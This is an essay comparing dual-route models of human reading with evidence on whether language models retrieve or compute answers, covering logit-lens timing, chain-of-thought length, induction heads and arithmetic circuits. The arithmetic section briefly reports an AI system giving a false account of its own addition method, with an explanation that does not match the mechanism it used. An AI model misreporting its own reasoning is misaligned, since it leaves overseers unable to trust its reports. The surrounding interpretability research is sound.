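Coltheart argued in 2005 that the common comparison of the two routes to racehorses is wrong, because people typically read irregular words such as PINT correctly but slowly. In a race, the reader should rhyme PINT with MINT if the rule route finishes first, and should say it correctly, without any delay from the rules, if the lexical route does.

The objection needs a qualification, because a race can make correct readings of irregular words somewhat slower than readings of regular words. When the rules finish first on a regular word, the reader gives a quick correct answer. When they finish first on an irregular word, the reader makes an error, and that trial drops out of the average for correct responses. If the rules win on a proportion *p* of trials for both kinds of word, then

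delay = *p* · (mean time when memory wins − mean time when the rules win).

If the routes race, the delay is therefore tied to the number of errors. In an experiment by Kathleen Rastle, Coltheart and colleagues, people took 553 milliseconds to read rare words with an irregularity in the second position and 526 milliseconds to read matched regular words. They made errors on about 20% of the irregular words and 5% of the regular ones. If the rules won the race on the extra 15% of trials, they would have had to finish about 180 milliseconds sooner than memory did when it won. The misreadings should then be very fast, and people in a hurry should make more of them.

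Time pressure doesn't seem to have this effect. *Experiments on the spelling-to-sound regularity effect in word recognition* (1978) reports that when a deadline forced people to respond faster than usual, regularity affected neither their speed nor their errors. A pooling model with a slow rule route explains this more easily, since the rules have less time to contribute to an early response. The test isn't decisive, because the regularity effect was small even without a deadline, and a deadline may change how people read.

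Pexman and Lupker describe a modified race model that Paap and Noel proposed in 1991. The faster route normally supplies the pronunciation, but the slower route can affect the response when the two routes produce conflicting pronunciations at nearly the same time. This can explain slow, correct responses, but it means the model is no longer a pure race.

Paap and Noel also asked people to read words while keeping other material in memory. *How Do Readers Pronounce Irregular Words in English?* (Bernstein, 1996) reports that the extra task made people faster at reading rare irregular words and slower at reading other words. The proposed explanation is that the task took away attention people needed to assemble pronunciations from rules, which would otherwise have interfered with reading the rare irregular words.

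A pure race predicts no such gain. If the rules slow down, memory wins more often, but the extra wins come on trials where memory was slow, so the average correct response should take slightly longer. The result is also hard to explain with Adelman and Brown's fitted version of the dual-route model, in which the rules barely hold back the correct phoneme. But the result may not be robust, since Bernstein found that whether it replicated depended on the participants and on how the experimenter defined an irregular word.

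### Does the rule route work from left to right?

If each route produced only a finished pronunciation, the position of an irregularity should make little difference. The position effect therefore suggests that partial results influence the response. In 1999, Rastle and Coltheart went further, arguing that the rule route must work through a word from left to right and that the effect ruled out every model that converts all the letters at once.

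Zorzi showed in 2000 that one such model could produce the effect. Both routes in his model process all the letters in parallel. One route learned the typical sounds of spellings from examples and did worst on words with early irregularities, because those words happened to have the least predictable spellings. When Zorzi adjusted the human data for predictability, the position effect was no longer statistically reliable.

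Rastle and Coltheart (2000) replied in *Serial Processing in Reading Aloud*, which has the same main title as the 1994 article. They accepted the simulation and conceded that their claim had been premature, but they rejected the reanalysis of the human data. In the words Zorzi analysed, every word with an unpredictable opening also had its irregularity there, so adjusting for the unpredictability removed the effect of the irregularity too. They also noted that vowels were equally unpredictable in words with second-position and third-position irregularities, but only the second-position irregularities had slowed readers. This is a good reason to doubt Zorzi's explanation of the human data, though it doesn't affect the simulation result.

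Kwantes and Mewhort had reproduced the position effect in 1999 without pronunciation rules. Their model searches a memory of 105,000 words one letter at a time. It retrieves the sounds of every word that still matches, then filters out the sounds that do not belong. Irregular words need more filtering because similarly spelled words bring in the wrong sounds.

The group that included Rastle and Coltheart then chose 52 new irregular words in which the position of the irregularity and its predictability were no longer correlated, and ran four rival models before testing people. Only the dual-route cascaded model showed a larger delay for earlier irregularities, of 11.6 cycles for the second position and 2.2 for the third. People showed delays of 27 and 4 milliseconds.

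This was a fairer test, but later evidence has weakened its result. Adelman and Brown's larger data set shows almost no difference between the second and third positions. *“Serial” effects in parallel models of reading* (2012) reports that another parallel model produces the position effect on the words from the 1999 experiment.

*The segment as the minimal planning unit in speech production and reading* describes another possibility, proposed by Kawamoto and colleagues, that people begin to speak as soon as a word's first sound is ready. A later irregularity then need not delay the start of the word, unless the word begins with a plosive such as P, which speakers cannot draw out while they prepare the next sound. An irregular second sound should therefore delay mainly words that begin with plosives, and experiments have found this pattern.

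The dispute over left-to-right processing is largely separate from whether the routes race or pool their outputs. Zorzi's model and the dual-route cascaded model differ in how the second route works, but both combine the outputs of two routes.

### Damage to one route

Brain damage provides separate evidence for two routes. People with surface dyslexia have particular trouble reading irregular words. Patterson and Behrmann describe patients who rhyme PINT with MINT and BROAD with ROAD. One patient, KT, correctly read only 47% of common irregular words and 26% of rare ones, but had almost normal accuracy on regular words and nonwords. MP, who had a milder form, correctly read 93% of the common irregular words and 73% of the rare ones. Damage to the lexical route would produce this pattern, because patients would then rely on the rules to pronounce words.

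People with phonological dyslexia have the reverse problem. They can still read familiar words, including irregular ones, but have trouble with nonwords, as they would if only the rule route were damaged. Coltheart's group imitated each condition by slowing one route in their program. Some children without brain damage show similar patterns while learning to read.

These cases are good evidence that pronunciations have two sources, but they don't show how the sources combine, because the surviving route would produce the pronunciation under a race model, a pooling model or a selection model.

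### The case for a single route

In 1996 Plaut and colleagues challenged the idea that reading requires both a mental dictionary and a set of rules. They trained a neural network with no separate entries for words and no explicit rules to turn letters into sounds. It learned all 2,972 words in its training set and read nonwords almost as well as people do. A spelling that has the same sound in many words builds strong connections, so the network settled on a pronunciation for MINT faster than for PINT. It failed on some nonwords that people find easy, such as JINJE, because no word in its training set ended that way.

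Damaging the network did not reproduce KT's reading, because any damage severe enough to spoil rare irregular words also spoiled nonwords. Plaut's group therefore trained another version with extra input to the sound units, to represent the contribution of word meaning. With this help, the direct pathway from letters to sounds could read only about 30% of rare irregular words by itself after long training, so removing the extra input produced errors like KT's. This explanation does not easily account for patients who have lost much of their knowledge of word meanings but still read irregular words normally. Plaut's group had to suppose that some people learn to read without relying on meaning.

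With the extra input, this model also pools the outputs of two routes. According to Coltheart, the remaining disagreement is over how many irregular words the second route misreads when it works alone. In the dual-route cascaded model it misreads all of them, while in Plaut's account the proportion varies between people and can reach at least 64%. Human reading times may fit Plaut's more gradual account better. Cortese and Simpson (2000) found that reading times depended more on how consistently a spelling is pronounced across words than on whether a word followed the rules. They also found that Plaut's model matched people's times best and the dual-route cascaded model least well.

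Hendrix and colleagues built a model that uses a single store of words for both words and nonwords. BAND activates its own entry and those of BANK, LAND and HAND, and each entry adds support for the sounds it contains. BOUGH also activates TOUGH, ROUGH and COUGH, which support the wrong final sounds. The model explains the delay for irregular words without a rule route. It still pools evidence, drawing on many memories at once, whereas in Logan's theory the memories race.

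Across 2,510 words, this model's predicted reading times correlated with human reading times at 0.515, compared with 0.224 for the dual-route cascaded model. When Hendrix and colleagues added a second route from letters to sounds, the correlation for a refitted version rose only from 0.500 to 0.501. The model does not produce the position effect, and they accept that processing letters from left to right might improve the model. It predicts only reading times and needs a separate checking mechanism to produce pronunciations.

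Comparisons of overall fit depend partly on each model's parameter settings. Adelman and Brown spent about six months searching for better settings for the dual-route cascaded model. A word's first sound alone explained 37% of the variation in human reading times. Adding the model's predictions raised this to 43% with the original settings and 50% with the new ones. A version with only the lexical route reached almost 49%, which suggests that the rules contribute little to the overall fit. But that version predicted a delay of less than 1 millisecond for irregular words, compared with about 8 milliseconds in people.

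The search also found faults that better settings could not fix. A second irregularity in a word slowed people by about 7 more milliseconds, but the model predicted no extra delay. The model responds only once its slowest phoneme is ready, so a shorter delay in a second phoneme does not slow the response further. Pooling within each phoneme may be right even if this rule for when to speak is wrong.

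Robidoux and Besner discuss a reading pattern that the dual-route cascaded model could not fully reproduce. When people read a list that contains only words, faint print slows them more on rare words than on common ones. When the list also contains nonwords, faint print slows them equally on both. Robidoux and Besner suggest that partial results pass between stages in some contexts, while in others one stage finishes before the next begins. If so, how people combine the two routes may depend on what they expect to read.

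### Predictions of the three architectures

Words such as PINT distinguish the three architectures because memory and the rules give different answers. The table shows what a pure version of each architecture, including selection models such as Rickard's, predicts for such tasks. Most of the evidence from reading favours pooling over a pure race, though much of it comes from small differences in average response times.

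| | Race | Pooling | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed when the routes agree | Faster on average than either route alone, because the quicker one supplies the answer | Faster than either route alone, because their support adds up | The usual speed of the chosen route |
| Speed of correct answers when the routes disagree | No slower than the correct route alone | Slower than when they agree, because the correct answer loses support or meets inhibition | The usual speed of the correct route, plus any extra time spent choosing |
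| Errors when the routes disagree | Whenever the wrong route finishes first | When the wrong answer gathers enough support to prevail | Whenever the system chooses the wrong route |
| Effect of conflict on the response | None, since only the first answer counts | Partial results from both routes affect speed and accuracy | None after the choice |
| Effect of slowing the wrong route | Fewer errors, but correct answers no faster | Fewer errors, and faster correct answers if the wrong route was inhibiting them | No effect unless it changes the choice |

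## Does a fast answer from a language model mean a retrieved one?

Race, pooling and selection models make different predictions about how long people take to answer. Testing those predictions on a language model requires a substitute for response time in seconds, which depends mainly on the hardware. Researchers have used the number of layers the input passes through before an answer emerges inside the model, and the number of tokens the model writes before giving its answer. A low count on either measure is weak evidence of retrieval. Models can compute some answers without writing anything, and they sometimes recall a simple fact only after writing at length.

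### Adding scores in a forward pass

In a race model, the response comes as soon as one process finishes. A standard transformer always runs all its layers, so it doesn't stop when one process finishes. If a stored association gives one answer the highest score by layer 10 of a 40-layer model, the other 30 layers still run and can raise the score of a different answer.

Suppose that memory adds 3 to the score of answer A, computation adds 2 to the score of answer B, and no other answer matters. To turn scores into probabilities, the model uses the softmax function, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

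P(A) = e³ / (e³ + e²) ≈ 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4) ≈ 73%

B gets the remaining 27%. The result would have been the same if the computation had contributed first. Without the computation, A's probability would have been 95%. If the computation had supported A as well, A's score would have been 5 and its probability more than 99%. Both processes affect the outcome on every run, as in a pooling model.

You couldn't tell this from answer frequencies alone. A program that picks answers at random according to these probabilities prints A 73% of the time, and A would also win 73% of the time in a pure race between two processes with exponentially distributed finishing times and rates of 20.1 and 7.4.

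Real transformers are also more complicated than the example because later layers read what earlier layers have added to the residual stream. A late layer could cancel one of the conflicting contributions, which would look more like selection than pooling. Pooling is a natural starting assumption because the contributions are added together, but experiments are needed to find out what a particular model does.

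### Layers as a clock

Although every layer runs, researchers can measure how many layers it takes for one answer to score higher than the alternatives. A common method, the logit lens, converts the residual stream after an intermediate layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) applied this method to 18 language models, comparing questions that have a tempting wrong answer with questions that don't. For example, many people think first of Chicago when asked for the capital of Illinois, which is Springfield, but few would give Marseille as the capital of France.

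Their "time to decision" is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead. They also measured "change of mind", using the logarithm of the correct answer's probability minus the logarithm of the wrong answer's. Call the lowest value of this difference at any layer *m* and its value at the last layer *f*. If *m* is zero or more, the wrong answer never led and the score is 0. Otherwise,

change of mind = min(0, *f*) − *m*.

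If the difference falls to −2 halfway through and ends at +1, the score is 2. If it ends at −0.5, the score is 1.5, because the correct answer made up only part of the gap.

Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, although change of mind did not follow this pattern for logical arguments or for sentences that went against gender stereotypes. For the questions about capitals, the wrong city led in the middle layers of OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized open model, before the correct one overtook it. The wrong city led throughout in the much smaller GPT-2, while the correct one did in the much larger Llama-3.1 405B.

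Hu and colleagues also had people type the capitals while a program logged every keystroke. Adding measures taken across the models' layers to their final scores often improved predictions of people's accuracy, response times and signs of hesitation, such as backspacing. These measures therefore seem to reflect something about difficulty. But a model probably retrieves both Springfield and Chicago, so a late decision between them is more likely to reflect competition between retrieved answers than calculation. An early lead also doesn't guarantee that an answer will win. In the transformer trained on falsified sums, the true total led at layer 2 and then lost.

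In some cases, information arrives too late for the model to use. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) borrows the term "race condition" from computing, where it means a fault that arises when a program runs two operations in parallel but needs one to finish before the other. The paper's prompts include pairs of sentences such as "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank", followed by a question about whether the bank is a financial institution. To answer correctly, the model must work out the meaning of "bank" before the question's tokens read from that word.

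The researchers mainly studied Gemma-2-9b-it, a small open model from Google, and made the task harder by adding unrelated sentences. The logit lens showed the model's eventual answer from about layer 20, roughly halfway through. Preventing other tokens from attending to the sentence about the fishing rod reduced accuracy when done in the early layers but hardly changed it when done in the later ones.

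They then copied the model's internal representation of "bank" from a later layer into an earlier one, which made the result of the later processing available sooner. Accuracy rose, and it rose by a similar amount when they held the copied representation fixed, so the extra processing it would otherwise have received was not the cause. They counted a success if any combination of layers worked, which gave the method many chances to succeed by luck. However, random changes to the representation helped far less, even with many attempts per question.

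This is good evidence that timing across layers can determine an answer, but it's a different kind of race from Logan's. In Logan's race, memory and counting can each answer a sum alone, whereas settling the meaning of "bank" is only a step that the rest of the process depends on. The closest case to a competition with memory used prompts in which Egypt had a new capital, Beirut, but the stored answer, Cairo, competed with information in the prompt, not with a calculation.

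Some models vary the number of layers they use. Early-exit methods stop a forward pass once an answer seems clear enough, and looped transformers send the input through the same layers more than once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, describes a stopping mechanism that the 2018 Universal Transformer could use. After each pass, a small trained function gives every token position a halting probability, and processing at that position ends when the running total crosses a threshold. Depth then behaves more like response time. But the stop signal comes from the network's shared state, so it doesn't require one of two separate processes to have finished.

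### Tokens as a clock

A chain of thought can be short or long, so its length looks more like a response time. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a 2025 experiment in which Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. The types also ranked similarly for people and models, with arithmetic the least demanding and ARC the most. ARC is a set of puzzles in which one must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

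Later studies have had mixed results. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a similar match after allowing for question length, since longer questions take people longer to read. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 items built around invented words. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more on the items that took people longer, but the study found no general match across models. The match can also disappear when answers are wrong. According to *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), models write more on problems they get wrong, while people spend less time when they get a problem wrong.

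Researchers disagree about what a token count measures, since a long chain of reasoning may reflect wordiness instead of work. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that giving a model a larger reasoning budget does not change how well its token counts match the times people take. It describes the token count as a coarse measure of how much a model computes and suggests that the depth of processing behind each token may be a better measure.

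Even a perfect correlation between the times people and models take would not show whether a model retrieved its answers or computed them. Logan could use response times in alphabet arithmetic to distinguish the two because he knew how many letters people had to count and could see the effect of that number fade with practice. A correlation across mixed problems shows only that people and models both take longer on the difficult ones, which may be difficult because a fact is hard to recall.

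### Computation without written steps

If response time is measured in tokens, a model that writes nothing before its answer has a time of zero. It may still have calculated the answer rather than retrieved it, because training can move a calculation from written steps into the forward pass. One method, implicit chain of thought, first trains a model on written steps, then gradually removes them until only the question and answer remain.

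In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Xiaoyan Bai, Chenhao Tan and their colleagues examined how a model trained with implicit chain of thought multiplies two four-digit numbers. According to a University of Chicago account, this model scored 100%, while models with standard training scored below 1%, whether they had two layers or twelve. Its early layers multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products at particular positions in the text, and its later layers fetched the products needed for each digit of the answer. The researchers could recover running sums from its internal activations but not from those of a standard model.

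Finding a running sum inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. But the two-layer model that had failed reached 99% accuracy when trained with an added objective that rewarded it for keeping track of running sums. This makes it much more likely that the sums contribute to the answer.

Researchers disagree about why standard training fails to teach models long multiplication. Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to a training method that does not encourage models to connect digits that are far apart. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the digits are far apart only because the model receives the numbers as a single line of text. When the digit products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby information, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. Both explanations are consistent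 with the finding that a model can carry out long multiplication without writing down any steps.

Someone who saw only the text from the model's training would see the steps disappear and the answers come at once. This is much like the change in Logan's participants, who stopped counting letters as they memorised the answers, except that the model had internalised the procedure instead.

Large commercial models can also do a lot without writing out their reasoning. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Rohan Subramani discusses early signs that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take people about 30 minutes, with no chain of thought. Earlier models seemed to manage only problems that take people two or three minutes. Subramani's first guess was that OpenAI had trained Astra on the test problems, in which case it might have retrieved the answers.

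To check, Subramani made up new questions and told Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to answer immediately. Each model gave 540 answers to 24 prompts, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of the answers. Several prompts asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. These prompts identified Belgrade in increasingly roundabout ways.

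| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the national capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" in place of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Astra probably hadn't stored answers to such odd questions. The individual facts surely come from memory, but the model has to connect them, and each added link gives it another chance to fail. A person might take longer when there are more links, but a model that must answer on its first token can't, so the extra difficulty can show up only as errors.

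The test is small and informal, and Subramani concedes that Astra may have skipped some of the steps. Both models also scored 0% on deciphering a coded message using an example. But the results still show that a model can work out an answer it has not stored without writing any steps.

It is unclear how Astra connects so many facts. Subramani suspects that it is a looped transformer. An ordinary transformer cannot retrieve a fact stored in its early layers if the need for it arises only in the later layers. A second pass through the same layers would give it another chance. Raschka also thinks looping is highly likely, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. The company's chief scientist has said only that the depth of computation in its frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

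### Written steps that help recall

A long chain of thought doesn't prove that a model computed its answer either. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied questions that mostly require no step-by-step reasoning, such as the year in which Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Each model had the same stored knowledge in both settings, and none could search the web. They took 1,000 questions from each of two tests of factual knowledge, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions.

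The researchers drew 100 answers to each question and estimated pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is correct. With a large *k*, this shows whether reasoning produces correct answers that the model would otherwise almost never give. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both tests, and nearly doubled it in some cases. Questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps did not benefit detectably more than simple ones, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison. Breaking a question into parts therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the gain.

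Gekhman and colleagues tested two other explanations on Gemini-2.5-Flash. They first replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler raised the share of correct answers on a single try from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the benefit did not come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. They call this effect a computational buffer, meaning that the model uses the extra forward passes for processing that does not depend on what the words mean.

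On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved as filler increased to about 2,000 tokens, then declined, and they never fully matched the results from real reasoning. Studies of older models found no benefit from filler unless researchers trained the models to use it.

The other explanation is factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. Without reasoning, Gemini-2.5-Flash named Jitari Malla when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from its reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. It again named Birendra, but it failed when they gave it filler instead of the facts. Across both tests, supplying extracted facts this way recovered most of the improvement in pass@k from reasoning.

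Priming can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was correct 71.1% of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were true, but only 32.2% of the time when at least one was false. Part of this gap exists because hard questions make errors more likely in both the facts and the answer, but a gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

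In the Nepal example, the chain of thought works more as a reminder than as a derivation. Filler is harder to classify, because the extra passes might search memory again or combine other facts relevant to the answer.

The related study *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Google Research, 2026) tried to separate recall from inference by identifying the facts a model has encoded, meaning that it can produce them when given a helpful context that doesn't reveal the answer. Models cannot produce some of these facts when simply asked. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall directly, but produced only 5–15% of the facts they had not encoded, which they would have had to infer or guess. This is strong evidence that thinking about simple facts mostly helps models find what they have already stored.

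*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not reason their best on factual questions unless prompted to think step by step, but that further reinforcement learning can improve their recall. It also points out that the most useful reasoning text is whatever helps the model recall the fact, so the text need not be logical or even intelligible to people.

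### Shared weights instead of separate memories

Instance theory holds that retrieval is obligatory. Facts that a model has stored but can't retrieve fit poorly with that claim, but they don't refute it, because Logan allowed for memories that arrive too late. The more serious problem is that language models don't store separate traces that could race each other.

In Logan's theory, each encounter with 36 + 59 adds another trace. Training a language model instead adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it processes every question. Consider a very simple model that describes each question by a list of features *x*. To score the answer "95", it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, written *w* · *x*. One training step on question 1 changes the weights by some multiple *c* of that question's features. The score of "95" for question 2 therefore changes by

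*c* · (*x*₁ · *x*₂).

Training a model on one question leaves its scores for another unchanged only if the two questions' features have no relevant overlap. The questions 36 + 59 and 37 + 59 share many features, so training the model to answer 95 to 36 + 59 also raises the score of 95 for 37 + 59, where it is wrong, until further training corrects the error. Storing a separate trace of 36 + 59 would leave the memory of 37 + 59 unchanged.

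Rickard's theory avoids the many traces but still keeps a record for each problem. The reading network that Plaut and colleagues trained is a closer comparison to a language model, because learning each word changed connections that the network also used for other words.

Logan's theory requires the algorithm to stay fixed while memory grows. Shared weights also make this hard to achieve in a language model, because the same training can change both how the model stores answers and how it computes them. In the multiplication experiment, training improved the internal computation so much that the model no longer needed the written steps.

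People also store another trace each time they answer a question, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so answering the same sum repeatedly does not make the model faster or more accurate. Examples in a prompt come closer to Logan's instances, because they remain separate pieces of text that attention heads can copy from. But adding more examples gives the model more text to process and does not make a forward pass any faster.

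One could still look for a power law by treating the number of times an answer appeared in training as practice and the layer at which it becomes the top prediction as response time. Even a close fit would be weak evidence for a race among memories, since most theories of skill can predict the same curve.

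## Are there separate routes inside a language model?

A language model cannot store memories as separate traces because they share the same weights, but training could still produce some components that retrieve answers and others that compute them. Researchers look for such specialised components by ablation, which means switching components off and recording which abilities get worse. Neuropsychologists reason in much the same way about patients with brain damage. Selective damage is weaker evidence for separate routes than it seems, although one example from language models supports the inference fairly well.

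### Two ways of copying text

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) took their hypothesis about copying in language models from research on reading. A person can copy a string such as "oane dnn t" only character by character, but can copy "the false azure in the windowpane" in larger pieces because the phrase means something. The researchers asked whether language models also copy in both ways, with tokens in place of letters.

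Earlier work had found induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains the word "waxwing", which the model splits into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" appears again, an induction head attends to the "ax" that followed it the first time and raises the score of "ax". Feucht and colleagues call these token induction heads. They also looked for concept induction heads, which would copy the meaning of a whole word at once.

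They searched for both with activation patching, which means copying activations from one run into another to test whether they cause a difference in output. The clean prompt had a random sequence of tokens followed by a name several tokens long, then the same random sequence and the first token of the name. In the corrupted prompt, the first half consisted of different tokens, so nothing in it pointed to the name. The researchers took one head's output from the clean run, at the position just before the name reappears, and inserted it into the corrupted run. If *c*₂ is the second token of the name, then

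concept copying score = P(*c*₂ with the head's clean output) − P(*c*₂ without it),

averaged over 1,024 names. A head that copies one token at a time would affect only the first token from that position, so an effect on the second suggests that the head carries the whole name. The token copying score uses random tokens instead of a name and measures the effect on the very next token.

In four open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, few heads scored highly on both measures. Token heads mostly attended to the token they were about to copy. Concept heads tended to attend to the last token of a word, where models are thought to gather the word's meaning. For random sequences, no head raised the probability of the second token by more than a third of the largest effect found for names, so the concept heads do not seem to copy arbitrary lists of tokens.

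The researchers then ablated the highest-scoring heads by fixing their outputs at the average for ordinary text. Each test prompt listed ten words, then repeated, translated or otherwise changed the list, leaving the last item for the model to fill in. Llama-2-7b, an older model from Meta, gave the clearest results.

| Task | Without the top token heads | Without the top concept heads |
|---|---|---|
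| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

After Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token heads in Llama-2-7b, the model paraphrased sentences it should have copied. It changed "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" to "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a short program, wrote a different program that does the same thing. The researchers compare these errors to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that led one patient to read CANARY as "parrot".

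Moving the outputs of concept heads between translation prompts gave further evidence that these heads carry meaning. When the researchers moved the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish into Italian to a prompt translating another word from Japanese into Chinese, the model wrote the Chinese word for "child". Moving the outputs of a different group, called function vector heads, changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. Translation therefore depends on at least two kinds of head, one for what to write and another for what task to perform, so "two routes" is a simplification even for copying.

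The separation was also less clean in other models. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms too. The researchers have no good explanation, but they note that Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, against at least 2 trillion for the others, and suggest that its two kinds of copying may be "somewhat fused". In OLMo-2-7b, ablating concept heads damaged nonsense copying, and some of the concept heads had been token heads earlier in training. Even in Llama-2-7b, the separation was weaker for single-token words.

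Later evidence from long texts fits the two-route account. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) studied 16 of 1,024 heads, which attend to earlier occurrences of the current token in a novel, and compared their selections with those of a rule that matches the preceding tokens exactly. In about a tenth of cases, the heads selected a different occurrence from the rule and were correct. That occurrence usually had no preceding token in common with the current passage, so the heads must have relied on something other than exact wording. The study was observational and did not try to separate the routes by ablation.

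Both routes copy from the prompt, so neither retrieves an answer learned in training or derives one. English copying survived the ablation of either group of heads, so each group can support it without the other. But the ablations don't show which group the undamaged model relies on, or whether it adds their contributions together.

### Parallel paths in arithmetic

Arithmetic is closer to the question, because a model could either remember a sum or work it out. Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel paths for 36 + 59, one for the rough size and one for the last digit. These paths can't be competitors in a race, because neither can produce the answer alone. Several numbers are near 92, and one number in every ten ends in 5.

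Lindsey and colleagues found the lookup-table entry for 6 + 9 active in text with no visible sums. One case was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began publication in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of the volume, 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 entry with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. A single memorised fact can therefore be used in many calculations, which makes it hard to separate retrieval from computation.

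This helps explain the model's false account of carrying the one. The researchers traced the answer again in the conversation where they had asked for an explanation, and found that the model had used the same components. They suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add through a separate process. Ordinary training does not ensure that the explanation matches the method the model uses.

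Nikankin and colleagues found that models do arithmetic with many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an even first number. When they switched off all the neurons for a single pattern and retested sums that fit it, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. It didn't fall further partly because each sum fits several patterns, and the remaining neurons still support the right answer.

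They also examined sums that Llama3-8B got wrong. On average, these involved more relevant neurons than the sums it got right, but total support for the correct answer was slightly weaker. A pooling model should fail in this way, through too little support for the right answer and not because some process came in first with a wrong result.

If Logan's theory applied to language models, a model might switch during training from an algorithm to memory, or perhaps the other way round. Nikankin and colleagues checked saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and found no sign of such a switch. At every stage they tested, ablating 25 of the relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero, so no other mechanism could take over. But the earliest version they tested came 23,000 steps into a run of 143,000, when the model was already good at arithmetic, so they would have missed an earlier switch.

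Kantamneni and Tegmark give a more orderly account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and they propose that the models add by manipulating these helices. They call this method the "Clock" algorithm. It resembles adding hours on a clock face, where turning 5 hours past 9 gives 2. Position around the coil can represent repeating properties such as the last digit, while position along it represents size.

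The two accounts may be less opposed than they seem. Many neurons that look like separate rules of thumb when examined alone, such as one that responds to every total ending in 5, could together carry out a rotation. The shared adding neurons in *Arithmetic in the Wild* also suggest a common calculation.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) looks for neurons shared across sums written as symbols, word problems and computer code. It finds the most important neurons for each form separately, then takes those common to all three. It cites Cheng and colleagues, who found that models solving word problems first form an abstract representation of the operation and then carry it out. Setting up a sum and working it out may therefore depend on different components. These would be successive stages of one route, though, because a model has to set up the sum before it can work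 it out.

### Two-step facts

Two-step questions allow a more direct comparison between retrieving an answer and computing it step by step. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model could first identify Texas and then recall its capital. It could also retrieve "Austin" directly if it had seen Dallas and Austin together often enough in training.

Lindsey and colleagues found both direct retrieval and step-by-step computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Components for Dallas activated components for Texas, which combined with those for "capital" to support the answer Austin, while a shortcut from Dallas also supported Austin. They mapped these routes in a simplified replacement for the model, built with the method in *Circuit Tracing*, so they tested the main links in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas components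 made the model name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas activations with California activations from a question about Oakland made it answer Sacramento.

This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step. It is weak evidence of how much the shortcut normally contributes, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate California. Without that intervention, both paths support Austin, and the simplest interpretation is that their contributions add together.

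Shortcuts make it hard to measure how well models combine facts in general. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" may appear together so often in a model's training data that it gives the right country without recalling 1984. They built a test that excludes questions open to such shortcuts, and asked models to answer without a chain of thought.

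The results depended heavily on the type of intermediate answer. The best models correctly answered over 80% of the questions whose separate facts they knew when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year, as in the Olympics example. They did far better with a chain of thought. A model may thus have a working two-step route for some kinds of fact and almost none for others. That is hard to reconcile with a general-purpose reasoning component that takes over whenever the model can't recall an answer directly.

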